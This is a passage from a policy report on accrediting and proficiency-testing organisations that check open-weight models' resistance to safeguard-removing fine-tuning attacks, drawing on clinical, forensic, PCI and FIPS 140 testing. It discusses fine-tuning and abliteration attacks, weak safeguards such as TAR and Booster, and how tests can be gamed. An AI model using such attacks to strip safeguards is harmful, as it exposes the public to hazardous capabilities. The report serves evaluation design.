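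The same problem arises when the laboratory turns a score into a verdict. Clause 7.8.6 requires a documented decision rule that accounts for the risk of a false accept, which here means passing a breakable safeguard. To calculate that risk, the laboratory needs its detection rate. But if the customer, a regulation or a standard prescribes the decision rule, the clause does not require the laboratory to consider the risk any further. A developer could therefore prescribe a limit on the average score of three seeds, and the laboratory could apply it without working out how often it passes breakable safeguards. Clause 7.1.2 does, however, require the laboratory to tell a customer when a requested method is inappropriate or out of date. A certifier could address the problem more directly by prescribing a rule based on the highest score.

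### Pass, fail and inconclusive in a cybersecurity laboratory

Cybersecurity laboratories face some of the same difficulties because they report verdicts more often than measured quantities. *A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (Gatri et al., 2026) studies TELIGENCIA Labs, a Tunisian laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025. It compares the draft of an EN 303 645 assessment with the reviewed version. EN 303 645 is a European security standard for internet-connected consumer devices, and the laboratory needed a verdict on 41 of its provisions.

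| Verdict | Draft | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 38 |
| Fail | 1 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 40 | 2 |

Gatri and colleagues attribute the change mainly to better evidence and clearer decision rules, not to additional testing alone. The reviewers had left notes on 12 provisions, and the final version cited specific evidence for ten of them, such as a named document or a recording of network traffic. Each column has one fail, but for a different provision. The provision that originally failed now passed, while another failed because the draft had wrongly treated a mandatory requirement as one the manufacturer did not claim to meet.

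The review clearly made the laboratory more decisive and may have made it more accurate, but nobody compared the 38 passes with an independent answer or with flaws that emerged later. A laboratory that had overlooked serious vulnerabilities could have produced the same table. Gatri and colleagues do not claim that their measure of ambiguity predicts missed vulnerabilities. The study covers one laboratory, which Gatri founded.

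Fine-tuning testers could still borrow the inconclusive verdict, which Gatri and colleagues regard as a legitimate result that prevents false passes. A tester needs this option when training collapses in the first few steps or the positive control fails. If the only options are "broken" and "not broken", such a failure will count in the safeguard's favor. The Tunisian laboratory settled most of its open verdicts with better documents, but a fine-tuning tester would have to run the attack again.

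### Fixed and flexible scopes

An accreditation covers only the activities in its scope, which the laboratory's name may not reflect. NASK's *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026) describes a Polish facility that has "AI" in its name but is accredited to test consumer devices against EN 303 645. A developer looking for an accredited AI tester could easily mistake the facility for one.

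With a fixed scope, the accreditation body assesses each new or modified test before the laboratory can offer it under accreditation. European Accreditation's *EA Requirements for the Accreditation of Flexible Scopes* (2023), which is mandatory for Europe's national accreditation bodies, acknowledges that this can take too long for a customer's deadline. For fine-tuning resistance, the delay also affects security, because attackers can use a new method the day it is published, while an accredited tester might spend months attacking models with an approved list of attacks that omits it.

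A flexible scope allows the laboratory to add tests within agreed boundaries without asking the accreditor first. The laboratory must have a documented process for designing, validating and authorizing each addition, and must keep an up-to-date list of the tests it offers. If a customer requests a test within the boundaries but not yet on the list, the laboratory can't issue an accredited report until it has completed that process. INAB's *Flexible scope of accreditation for ISO 17025 and ISO 15189 testing laboratories*, the Irish accreditor's policy, states that flexibility does not reduce the validation requirements in any way.

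The boundaries of the scope would determine which attacks a tester could add by itself. If the scope covered "further training of a language model's weights", the tester could add a new fine-tuning method but not abliteration, which edits the weights without training. A scope covering any modification of the weights would include both, but the accreditation body would need confidence in a much broader range of skills. The accreditation body should also watch for removed attacks, because removing one can make every later safeguard look stronger. Adding an attack can only raise the highest score found, as long as the budget grows with it.

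European Accreditation lets national bodies decide whether to grant a flexible scope, but they must consider the stability of the laboratory's technical staff and their own familiarity with the work. It warns that the competency requirements for new and emerging activities may not yet be fully known, which fits fine-tuning attacks well. The field has an unusually strong need for flexible scopes, but accreditation bodies have little basis for granting them yet. A tester might start with a fixed scope and earn flexibility by showing, attack by attack, that its validation process works.

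Automation adds another source of change, since a tester may let an AI agent write attack code or choose training settings. The UK and German accreditation bodies, UKAS and DAkkS, address such tools in *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*. A laboratory that adopts one must notify its accreditation body and, if the tool takes part in the evaluation, validate it. The laboratory may not leave the final decision on conformity to the AI. If the agent runs on a commercial model, an update by the provider could change the strength of the attacks, so the tester would presumably have to validate the agent again.

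### Does accreditation certify only paperwork?

Much of the standard concerns documents. IAS's *AF04 Assessment Checklist for 17025* (2025), which quotes many of the clauses, repeatedly covers whether the laboratory has a procedure and keeps records. Assessors' findings at the Tunisian laboratory in 2025 were minor and mostly concerned management: unclear authority to sign reports, incomplete records on cloud services, and poor tracking of reissued reports. A team with excellent records might do well in such an assessment despite a weak search for attacks, and skilled attackers with poor records would fail.

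Defenders of accreditation can reply that the standard also covers performance. According to ISO, the 2017 edition replaced some prescriptive requirements with performance-based ones. Validation requires evidence that the method works, and assessors can watch the staff use it. Many fields also have proficiency tests, in which laboratories examine items for which the organizer already knows the correct results. NVLAP treats an unacceptable result on a well-characterized item as a nonconformity in itself. Leaman and Hackett explain that if a laboratory fails to resolve it, NVLAP will deny or suspend its accreditation, even if its records are good.

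This reply is convincing for fields that have such items. But the standard calls for reference materials and blind samples "where appropriate", and for comparison with other laboratories "where available and appropriate". No proficiency test for fine-tuning attacks appears to exist, so a tester could truthfully say that none is available. Even in product security, a much older field, the Tunisian laboratory had no plan for taking part in comparisons. It had also adopted a performance criterion meant for numerical measurements, although its results were pass or fail. The assessors noticed both problems, which counts in favor of accreditation, but their findings did not show how many vulnerabilities the laboratory misses.

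Watching staff work doesn't fill this gap. An assessor can see whether they carry out an attack correctly, but only an assessor who already knows of a better attack will notice that it is missing. Until accreditation bodies have models of known strength to give testers, assessors could catch faults like TAR's repeated seeds but couldn't distinguish a tester that breaks half of all breakable safeguards from one that breaks nearly all.

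## Proficiency testing with known-answer samples

An accreditation body that had models with known resistance to fine-tuning could use them to run a proficiency test. It would give several testers the same models and score their results against criteria set in advance. Proficiency tests usually use known-answer samples, whose correct results the organizer knows but hides from the testers. If a tester fails to break a model that the organizer knows can be broken, the organizer can count the miss.

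Hospital laboratories have taken proficiency tests since the 1940s. Belk and Sunderman sent them anonymous specimens and found that the results varied widely, as Peterson and Gaensslen recount in *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing* (2001), a report to the US Department of Justice. By the end of the 1960s, the spread in results between laboratories had fallen by half or more for every substance in the original survey except cholesterol.

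### How a test runs

ISO/IEC 17043 sets the rules for organizers of proficiency tests. Under the current edition (ISO/IEC, 2023), a laboratory is any organization that provides information on items from experimental observation. An item can be a data set as well as a physical sample, so model weights should qualify. Accreditation bodies also assess organizers against this standard, and organizers had until 31 May 2026 to move from the 2010 edition, according to ILAC's *Publication of ISO/IEC 17043:2023* (2023).

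In a proficiency test for lead in drinking water, the organizer first writes a plan, which must cover what participants will do, how it will set the correct values and score the results, and how it will prevent collusion. The organizer then dissolves lead in a large volume of water and fills the sample bottles from that batch. The samples should resemble those the laboratories normally receive.

Next, the organizer measures some of the finished bottles, usually picked at random, to check that they are uniform. Otherwise a laboratory could fail because it received an odd bottle. The organizer also checks stability, because the lead must stay in solution until the last laboratory has measured it. Uniformity is easy to ensure for model weights, because every participant can download an identical file and confirm its hash. Stability is harder to ensure, because even though the file doesn't change,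 a new attack published halfway through the round could make a difficult model easy for whoever tests it last. ISO/IEC requires organizers to confirm the properties of items they reuse. For models, that would mean attacking them again with the newest methods.

Participants receive the items with a deadline and instructions to treat them like routine samples. The organizer keeps the correct values secret until the results are in, then scores the results and reports back with comments on likely causes of error. Different causes call for different remedies. According to Peterson and Gaensslen, when Jenny and colleagues investigated failures at toxicology laboratories, they traced many wild results to misread instrument codes or mishandled printouts, and most systematic errors to faults such as calibration drift. A fine-tuning tester that missed a breakable model might have a bug in its training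 code, or it might not know the method that works.

### Where the correct answer comes from

The organizer can set the correct result, which ISO/IEC calls the assigned value, in three broad ways. The cleanest is to build a sample with a known answer. For example, an organizer that weighs lead before dissolving it in a sample knows the concentration without measuring it. The equivalent for fine-tuning attacks is a reference model, a set of weights with a safeguard of known strength. This method works better for weak safeguards than for strong ones. An organizer that deliberately builds a flaw into a safeguard knows at least one way to break it, but can't be sure that a safeguard built without a deliberate flaw has no accidental ones.

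An organizer can also ask one or more expert laboratories to examine the item. In a test of attackers, the experts would report the most harmful model they could produce, but a participant might produce a more harmful one.

The third way is consensus, in which the organizer derives the value from the participants' own results. Peterson and Gaensslen warn that laboratories may then calibrate themselves to a biased figure. For yes-or-no items, ISO/IEC gives the example of requiring at least 80% of participants to agree. This rule would work very badly for attacks, because a safeguard is breakable if 20% of testers break it in a way that others can repeat, even if the other 80% fail.

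### Scoring a measurement

ISO (2022) covers the statistics in a companion standard, ISO 13528. The most common score for a numerical result is the z-score:

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*,

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the assigned value, and *σ* is the spread that the organizer expects from laboratories that do the work properly. The organizer may take *σ* from expert judgment, earlier rounds, a statistical model or the current results.

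Suppose the water contains 10.0 micrograms of lead per liter, *σ* is 0.8, and a laboratory reports 12.0. Then *z* = 2.0/0.8 = 2.5. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, a score of 3 or more in either direction is unacceptable, and anything in between, like this laboratory's 2.5, is a warning. If results follow a bell curve, a competent laboratory will score outside ±2 about 5% of the time and outside ±3 about 0.3% of the time.

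The assigned value may itself be uncertain. If its standard uncertainty is 0.6, the organizer can replace *σ* with √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0. The score for the same laboratory result then falls to 2.0, which is just acceptable. ISO 13528 generally recommends keeping this uncertainty below 0.3*σ*, or 0.24 here, so that it hardly affects scores.

The z-score penalizes results that are too high as heavily as those that are too low. That makes sense for measuring lead but not for testing how well someone can attack a model. Suppose ten testers fine-tune the same model, whose safeguard is meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge. Nine bring its WMDP score back to about 40%, and the tenth, which knows a better method, reaches 62%. With a consensus value of 40% and a *σ* of five points, the best attacker has a z-score of 4.4 and fails. If the organizer instead uses the highest score it can reproduce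 as the assigned value, the testers are ranked correctly, because the tenth gets a z-score of zero and the other nine get about −4.4.

### Scoring a verdict

Many testers will report only "broken" or "not broken". ISO allows organizers to use the same standard when participants sort items into known categories. The organizer compares each verdict with the assigned one and counts false "broken" and false "not broken" verdicts separately.

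For example, an organizer might send out 40 models, including 20 that can be broken within the stated budget and 20 that have resisted everything the organizer could try.

| | Tester reports "broken" | Tester reports "not broken" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 breakable models | 17 | 3 |
| 20 resistant models | 1 | 19 |

The tester's detection rate is 17/20, or 85%, and its false-alarm rate is 1/20, or 5%. It gave the right verdict on 36 of the 40 models, or 90%, but that figure depends on the share of models that were breakable. If only four of the 40 had been breakable, a tester that never broke anything would also have scored 90%.

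If a tester reports breaking a safeguard that the organizer labeled resistant, the organizer should investigate before deducting points. The attack may have left the model useless, in which case the tester's usefulness check failed to catch the damage. But if the tester can provide a harmful, working model and the steps that produced it, the organizer's label was wrong. ISO/IEC allows the organizer to correct such labels, provided the plan covers corrections and participants know about them beforehand.

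A scoring scheme can weight misses and false alarms differently. ISO/IEC mentions schemes that give no penalty points for a harmless mistake, one for a minor mistake and three for a serious one. In a test of fine-tuning attackers, a miss should carry a larger penalty than a false alarm, because the developer can recheck a wrong "broken" verdict but can't recall weights published after a miss. ISO/IEC also discourages averaging scores over several items, since a good average can hide a failure on one of them.

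### How many items a test needs

If a tester has a detection rate *d* and the organizer randomly picks *n* breakable models of the kind the tester will meet in practice, the chance that the tester breaks all of them is *d*^*n*. A tester who breaks only 80% of such models still has an 11% chance of a perfect score on ten, so ten out of ten is weak evidence of a high detection rate.

The 95% lower bound is the detection rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance. Setting *d*^*n* = 0.05 gives

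*d* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

The last column of the table uses Bayes' rule, as in the earlier calculation, to show the chance that a safeguard is breakable after the tester reports "not broken". It assumes that 90% of submissions are breakable and that the tester's detection rate is only as high as the bound.

| Breakable models, all broken | 95% lower bound on the detection rate | Chance that a "not broken" safeguard is breakable |
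|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 80% |
| 10 | 74% | 70% |
| 20 | 86% | 56% |
| 59 | 95% | 31% |
| 299 | 99% | 8% |

If an organization misses none of *n* known-answer samples, its highest plausible miss rate is roughly 3/*n* for all but the smallest tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which sets test requirements for biometric systems, has sections on it.

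A proficiency test of ordinary size therefore can't establish the nearly 99% detection rate that a certifier would want when most submissions are breakable. Even 59 models would be expensive to test, because a search as wide as that of Hossain and colleagues, at 360 runs per model, would take more than 21,000 runs.

Requiring a perfect score also fails good testers. A tester that catches 99% of breakable safeguards would miss at least one of 59 models about 45% of the time. If the organizer allows one miss, the test needs 93 models to show the same 95% detection rate, and this tester would pass 76% of the time.

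The formula also assumes that the items are independent, an assumption an organizer can easily violate. For example, an organizer could produce 59 models by applying TAR to the same base model with 59 random seeds. A tester that knows how to break TAR would probably break nearly all of them, and one that doesn't might break none. Either result would mostly measure the tester's skill against TAR. The effective sample size is closer to the number of different weaknesses in the test than to the number of models.

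### Declared and blind tests

Most proficiency tests are declared, so the laboratory knows which samples are part of the test. In a blind test, the organizer disguises the samples as an ordinary job. Peterson and Gaensslen reviewed studies that compared the two kinds of test in clinical and drug-testing laboratories.

| Field | Correct in declared tests | Correct in blind tests |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in urine, US government surveys, 1973–1980 | 100% | 36–60% |
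| Drugs in urine, professional society surveys, 1987 and 1989 | 99.2% | 97% |
| HIV, US Army, 1988 | 100% | 99.6% |

Boone and colleagues found in 1982 that blind scores were 27 percentage points below the average for mailed, declared tests, and rated every laboratory's blind performance unacceptable. Hansen, Caudill and Boone followed 13 laboratories from 1973 to 1981. Missed drugs made up a larger share of the errors on blind samples than on declared ones, and blind results did not improve significantly over the period, despite better methods.

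Peterson and Gaensslen conclude that later studies often found little or no difference between blind and declared tests, presumably because of better technology and higher standards, though some of these studies may have been too small to detect one. The best evidence comes from Schalla and colleagues, who divided HIV specimens so that the same laboratory received one part as a patient sample and another as a declared test. Of 6,967 pairs, the laboratories erred on 25: 14 on the blind part only, nine on the declared part only, and two on both. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to nine about 40% of the time.

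Averages can still hide individual laboratories that do much worse when they don't know they are being tested. Reilly and colleagues compared 22 laboratories that measured lead in blood. Most did about equally well on declared and blind samples, but six scored above 80% on declared samples and below 80% on blind ones, and two of those six dropped by more than 35 points. In the 1987 and 1989 surveys of drug testing, the researchers called the blind and declared results comparable, yet the share of drugs that laboratories missed rose from 0.8% on declared samples to 2.4% on blind ones, while false positives did not increase. If a fine-tuning tester's miss rate tripled, the odds that a safeguard it failed to break is breakable would also triple.

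One proposed cause of the missed drugs is that laboratories chose a cheaper, less sensitive method when the customer hadn't specified one. Fine-tuning testers would face the same temptation, and might search 40 settings per attack in a proficiency test but only five in a routine job for a customer in a hurry.

Forensic laboratories have also tried blind tests. In a blind program for firearms examiners, Neuman and colleagues found no cases in which an examiner matched items from different firearms or ruled out a true match. Examiners could also report an inconclusive result, so they may not have resolved every comparison.

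The main obstacle to blind testing is the work involved. To run 15 blind tests of DNA laboratories, Peterson and Gaensslen had to manufacture evidence and find police forces willing to submit it. In the first ten tests, one laboratory recognized the case as a test and two cases were never finished, one because of a backlog and the other because of a misunderstanding with the police. Peterson and Gaensslen estimated that a blind test costs between seven and 50 times as much as a declared one. ANZPAA's *Double Blind System Testing*, a model framework for forensic laboratories, also describes blind tests as hard to organize but useful for estimating error rates in casework.

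Blind tests of organizations that test fine-tuning resistance would need a developer willing to submit the organizer's model as its own. The field has so few developers and testers that a tester might well guess the model is a test sample. However, a model file is easy to send and can look exactly like a customer's.

### Special care and shared answers

In a 1988 survey by Cembrowski and Vanderlinde, some laboratories admitted to improving their results by measuring test samples repeatedly or giving them to a chosen analyst. Others said they ran the samples right after calibrating the equipment, or waited until it was working at its best. US rules now require clinical laboratories to attest that they gave test samples no special treatment, but this relies on the laboratories to report honestly.

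Peterson and Gaensslen cite a 1985 study that documented collusion among doctors' office laboratories in a small area. ISO/IEC requires organizers of proficiency tests to plan against collusion and falsified results, and considers the risk greater when one item passes from laboratory to laboratory over a long period.

Collusion would be easy in a fine-tuning test because the answer to a difficult item might be only the name of an attack and a few settings, which testers could share in a short message. Giving every tester a different model would make copying harder, but the organizer would then have to show that the models are equally difficult.

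Special care with the test samples is less of a problem if the purpose is to find out whether a tester can do the work at all. A team that assigns its best attacker and still misses half of the breakable models has shown that it isn't ready. But the score misleads a certifier who takes it to describe routine work by the team's other members.

### Planted flaws in the payment card industry

The payment card industry runs a proficiency test that closely resembles what testers of fine-tuning resistance would need. Businesses that handle card payments must have an approved scanning vendor check their internet-facing systems for vulnerabilities, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *ASV Resource Guide* (2024). The Council, which the major card brands founded, approves the vendors.

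To become an Approved Scanning Vendor (ASV), an applicant must scan a simulated customer network in which the PCI Security Standards Council has planted vulnerabilities and configuration errors, according to the Council's *Become an ASV*. A Council representative first plays a client on the telephone to see whether the applicant can work out which systems to scan. The applicant then runs its tools, reports what it found and answers questions. Applicants that fail may pay to try again, but after three failures the Council may make them wait or bar them altogether. Approved vendors retake the test every year. Under the Council's *Qualification Requirements For Approved Scanning Vendors (ASV)* (2017), an independent laboratory conducted the test, and a vendor that failed the annual round lost its approval if it had not remedied the failure within 90 days after its requalification date.

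This is a declared test, and the vendor knows its date in advance. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, ran something close to a blind test. They built an online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle detect, and ordered scans from six vendors as an ordinary customer. After each scan they fixed only what the vendor insisted on, until the vendor certified the shop.

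| Vendor | Approved by the Council | Detectable flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the vendor certified the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 (72%) | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4, which share a system | Yes | 17 (59%) | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 (55%) | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 (55%) | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 (24%) | 25 |

All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws. None found either of the two places where an attacker could inject database commands through a login page, a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Traffic records indicated that the scanners had looked for this kind of flaw.

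The approved vendors had all passed the Council's test, so passing did not guarantee a high detection rate in service. The test may still have kept out worse vendors. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that two unapproved vendors are too few for a comparison, and one of the two found as many flaws as one of the approved vendors. It is also unclear how much of the shortfall comes from vendors trying harder on the Council's test, because the two sets of flaws differed. The Council told Rahaman and colleagues that its test leaves out flaws with a severity score below 4, but that can't explain why vendors missed some of the most severe flaws. The Council also pointed out that scanners must avoid disrupting live websites, which makes some flaws hard to detect.

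All six vendors noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, an automatic failure under the Council's guidelines, but only two demanded a fix. Rahaman and colleagues note that a lenient vendor may earn more than a strict one, since customers can tire of failing. A proficiency test that scores only the list of flaws found would miss this leniency. For fine-tuning testers, the organizer should therefore score both the attack results and the final verdict.

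The Council said it keeps changing its test to stop vendors from gaming it, and that it warns or removes vendors after customer feedback. Changing the test is sensible, but customer feedback is a weaker check, because a shop that wants its certificate has little reason to complain that the scan was too easy. A developer eager to release a model would have just as little reason to complain about an easy test.

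Rahaman and colleagues also scanned 1,203 real websites that took card payments and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. They assumed that most of these sites had passed an approved scan, since banks require one, but couldn't confirm it for each site.

### What a pass predicts

Proficiency scores give some indication of everyday quality. Peterson and Gaensslen cite an extensive review by Shahangian that found better scores in laboratories that also did well on other indicators of quality. Laboratories also tend to improve during their first three or four years of proficiency testing, but two of the studies Peterson and Gaensslen cite attribute improvement mainly to training and to the withdrawal of poor laboratories. A rising average among organizations that test fine-tuning resistance might likewise mean only that the weakest had stopped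 taking part.

A pass is weaker evidence of competence if the items are too easy. In one review of toxicology tests from the 1970s, most of the acceptable measurements in blind samples were of familiar substances such as alcohol. A fine-tuning test made up of ordinary chat models would have the same weakness, and nearly every tester would pass. Organizers may also choose the difficulty to serve other aims, such as helping laboratories find their own mistakes. Koehler (2013), in *Proficiency tests to estimate error rates in the forensic sciences*, called for tests designed specifically to estimate error rates. A test of this kind for fine-tuning attacks would need to include safeguards that some credible testers fail to break.

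Declared tests also don't show whether a laboratory mixes up its customers' samples, because the test sample arrives clearly labeled. Glenn and Hathaway disguised control samples as patient specimens in a hospital laboratory and found that the measurements were about as good as in declared tests, but they also found lost reports, clerical errors and misidentified specimens. Similarly, a fine-tuning tester could attack a model well but report on the wrong version of it.

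A failed test is easier to interpret than a pass. A tester that misses many fair items when it knows it is being watched will probably miss at least as many in routine work. A pass shows that the tester could break safeguards like those in the test when it was trying. To rely on a pass for other work, a certifier needs evidence that the tester searches as thoroughly in routine work and that the safeguards are similar. For example, a tester that broke 59 models trained to refuse harmful requests has not shown that it can restore knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data.

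## How laboratories that test cryptographic modules under FIPS 140 are checked

Cryptographic modules are the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles the keys. Before a laboratory can test them for the US and Canadian governments, it must find the faults that officials have planted in a sample module. The laboratories mostly do conformance testing, which compares a product with a list of written requirements. Testers of fine-tuning resistance would be doing something similar if a certifier drew up a fixed list of fine-tuning attacks.

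### From the vendor to the certificate

Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-3 sets the security requirements for cryptographic modules. US federal agencies that need encryption must use validated modules, and data encrypted any other way counts as unprotected, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025). NIST runs the validation program with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Before the two announced it in 1995, each government office had to judge encryption products for itself. FIPS 140-3 has replaced FIPS 140-2, and the US Election Assistance Commission's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives 22 September 2026 as the date by which all FIPS 140-2 modules would move to a "historical" list.

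A vendor chooses and hires a laboratory accredited by NVLAP, the US accreditation program described earlier. The requirements cover 11 areas at four security levels. For each requirement, the test standard gives a statement that must be true of the module, the evidence the vendor must supply, and the steps the tester must take. If the laboratory finds a fault, the vendor fixes it and the laboratory tests again. Once the module conforms, the laboratory sends its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), where government reviewers question the laboratory and, if satisfied, issue a certificate.

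The government review can take a long time. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* tracks an Intel module that spent 341 days in the process up to May 2026, including 250 days waiting for the review to start. Developers of open-weight models might well refuse to wait that long. The reviewers also work mainly from the laboratory's report. They can notice a skipped test or contradictory claims, but if the tester overlooked a fault, the report may look sound.

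### Exams, visits and a module with planted faults

*NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022), the current edition of NIST Handbook 150-17, sets out what these laboratories must do beyond ISO/IEC 17025. Testers need a technical degree or equivalent experience, and a supervisor must watch each of them work once a year. A laboratory must always have at least two certified testers, and a certified tester must perform every test or be present and take responsibility for it.

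Testers are certified solely by exam, so they don't need to have tested a module before. An outside organization administers the exam, which has about 100 questions covering six areas, including physical security, algorithms and key management. Testers must pass it again every four years. NVLAP won't schedule its first visit to a laboratory until two of the laboratory's staff have passed.

The visit typically lasts two or three days. The assessors interview staff individually and may quiz them as a group, partly to see whether the knowledge is spread across the team or confined to one person. They also inspect the equipment, such as the drills and solvents used to try to penetrate a module's casing. To test at the higher security levels, the laboratory needs a temperature chamber and an oscilloscope or logic analyzer, though it may rent them.

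The laboratory then receives the sample module, which the handbook calls a proficiency artifact. The CMVP builds it with one or more features that violate the standard. The laboratory must find and document each fault and the requirement it violates. The CMVP also acts as the vendor, and may supply deliberately incomplete documents to see whether the laboratory asks the right questions. The laboratory may not share the artifact with anyone. It can set its own pace, but must complete the whole application within a year.

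| Check | What a pass mainly shows |
|---|---|
| Degrees, experience and training records | Background knowledge |
| Certification exam | Knowledge of the rules and the prescribed tests |
| Questions during the visit | The same knowledge, and how widely the team shares it |
| Inspection and demonstration of tools | Ability to carry out the prescribed tests |
| Module with planted faults | Ability to find violations of the standard |
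| Review of reports on real modules | Ability to write complete and consistent reports |

The artifact is the only one of these checks in which the organizer knows beforehand what the tester should find, but it is a fairly small test. If it contained five unrelated faults, a laboratory that catches 80% of such faults would find all five about a third of the time. The faults also violate requirements that the tester can read, so finding them takes care and technical skill but not necessarily a new idea, and a team that does very well on the artifact could still be poor at devising attacks.

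After a laboratory is accredited, the CMVP may send it another artifact but doesn't have to. NVLAP and the CMVP treat the laboratory's ordinary reports as continuing proficiency tests. These reports help them judge the quality of the laboratory's work but, like any tester's own verdicts, can't show what share of faults it misses.

### When a laboratory loses its accreditation

NVLAP may suspend a laboratory that loses key technical staff, leaves problems found during a visit unresolved, or submits deficient reports or too few of them. The handbook requires at least three reports in two years, while NIST's later manual calls for two a year.

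The CMVP measures deficient work with penalty points.

| Problem | Points |
|---|---|
| Basic process error, such as sending a report to the wrong address | 1 |
| Significant quality error, such as missing or inconsistent technical claims | 2–3 |
| Severe process error, such as mishandling sensitive information | 4 |
| Security flaw discovered in the module, or deliberate misrepresentation of it | 5 |

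A laboratory that collects 12 points within two years faces suspension. Repeated offenses can add extra points, but no offense can count for more than five. A laboratory would therefore face suspension for 12 misaddressed reports but not for two flawed modules, which would add up to ten points.

The points also aren't adjusted for how many modules a laboratory submits. A laboratory with two flawed modules out of ten gets ten points, while one with three out of 100 gets 15 and faces suspension. A laboratory gets points for a flaw only if somebody discovers it, so one whose modules receive little scrutiny can look better than it is. Outsiders may challenge a certificate, in which case the CMVP asks the laboratory that tested the module to assess the complaint and then reviews its answer.

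A certifier of fine-tuning resistance could use such a system to punish careless reporting. But to estimate a tester's detection rate, the certifier would need a stronger team to attack a random sample of the models the tester had passed.

### Algorithm tests with one right answer

Before the CMVP validates a module, the laboratory has to test the module's encryption algorithms. A NIST server generates the inputs, the laboratory runs them through the module, and the server compares the outputs with the correct ones. This known-answer testing checks the module, whereas the proficiency tests described earlier used known answers to check the tester.

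The method works well because many encryption algorithms have only one correct output for each input. For example, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) turns a key and a 128-bit block of data into another 128-bit block. A program that produced blocks at random would match a given answer once in 2^128 attempts on average. Some algorithms, such as certain digital signatures, use random numbers and so have many valid outputs, but a checker can still verify a given signature.

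A module that gives the correct answer on one input may still give wrong answers on others. By the same formula as for repeated attacks, 300 random inputs leave only a 5% chance of missing a bug that affects 1% of inputs. But if the bug affects one input in four billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. Test designers therefore also choose inputs that test awkward parts of the calculation.

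The tester has little influence on the result, because two laboratories that run the same inputs through the same product should get the same outputs. For this part of the accreditation, Moore and colleagues therefore require the laboratory to show that it can keep a test setup working with the NIST server, protect its access key, and test at least one algorithm in two operating environments.

Random number generation is harder to check because no particular output is correct. Suppose a manufacturer's generator encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES, using a key that the manufacturer knows. The output will pass ordinary statistical tests for randomness, yet the manufacturer can predict all of it. The program therefore combines automated tests with a human review of the laboratory's argument about the source of the unpredictability. At least two of the laboratory's experts must pass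 an exam on analyzing such sources.

A fine-tuning test is more like checking a random number generator than checking AES. The tester can measure how harmful the altered model is, but has no server that can confirm whether a better attack exists.

### Fixed tests for leaks of secret keys

A device that computes AES correctly can still leak its key. Its power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing may vary slightly with the secret data it processes, and an attacker can measure these variations without opening the device. Specialists call this a non-invasive or side-channel attack.

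The current edition of ISO/IEC 17825 (ISO/IEC, 2024) sets pass/fail tests for such leaks at security levels 3 and 4, the two highest. These include tests for timing attacks and for simple and differential analysis of power and emissions. ISO/IEC calls the approach "push-button", meaning that the tests are technically sound, repeatable and moderate in cost. A FIPS 140-3 certificate does not by itself mean that a module has passed these tests, because the CMVP can substitute its own metrics (Schaffer, 2020, *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics*).

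Critics object that the standard looks for statistical signs of a leak without considering particular attacks. The tester does not have to recover a key, and a device that passes can still be weak. A common leakage test shows how this happens. The tester measures the device's power use many times with one fixed input and many times with random inputs, then computes

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂),

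where *m* is the average of each group, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of measurements. By convention, a value beyond ±4.5 counts as a leak.

Suppose the true difference between the averages is one twentieth of the standard deviation. With 5,000 measurements in each group, *t* will be around 2.5 and the device will probably pass. With 50,000 in each group, *t* will be around 7.9 and the device will almost certainly fail, even though the leak is the same size. An attacker who can take more measurements than the laboratory may be able to exploit a leak that the laboratory reported as absent.

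More measurements won't help if the test uses the wrong statistic. Designers often protect a secret bit by masking it. The device picks a random bit and processes it, then later processes a second bit, which equals the random bit if the secret is 0 and is its opposite if the secret is 1.

| Secret bit | Possible pairs | Average of the first bit | Average of the second bit | Do the two bits match? |
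|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Always |
| 1 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never |

A test that compares averages at each moment will find nothing, however long it runs, because the averages don't depend on the secret. But an attacker who compares the two moments with each other can recover the bit. ISO/IEC 17825 mainly tests for leaks that show up in the averages. Such a test can still catch badly protected devices, but it can also flag a statistical leak that is too small or too indirect for anyone to extract a key from it.

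The handbook requires the people who run these tests to be proficient in timing attacks and power analysis, and to know the pass/fail metrics. But the only proficiency test it specifically requires for this work is the general certification exam. It does not require them to extract a key from a device with a known leak, which would test their attacking skill more directly.

### A fixed list of fine-tuning attacks

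A certifier could write a similar standard for open-weight models. It might specify one measure of harm, a limit on the highest score, and the attacks and range of settings that Hossain and colleagues used. Developers would know what to expect and what the test would cost. An accreditation body could give two testers the same model and check whether their scores differed by more than random seeds would explain. This might have exposed the fault in the original TAR tests if the second tester had used different data-loading software.

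Developers could also train their safeguards against the listed attacks, which is how Booster came to look so effective against a weakened attack. Preparing for a test is harmless when the test covers everything the product has to do. For example, a product that gives the right answer to every possible AES input implements AES correctly. But a safeguard that survives every attack on a list may fix only the weaknesses those attacks exploit. The certifier could change the random seeds, training examples and learning rates for each test, much as the NIST server can send new inputs. That would make it harder to prepare for one exact run, but it would not reveal a weakness to a method that isn't on the list.

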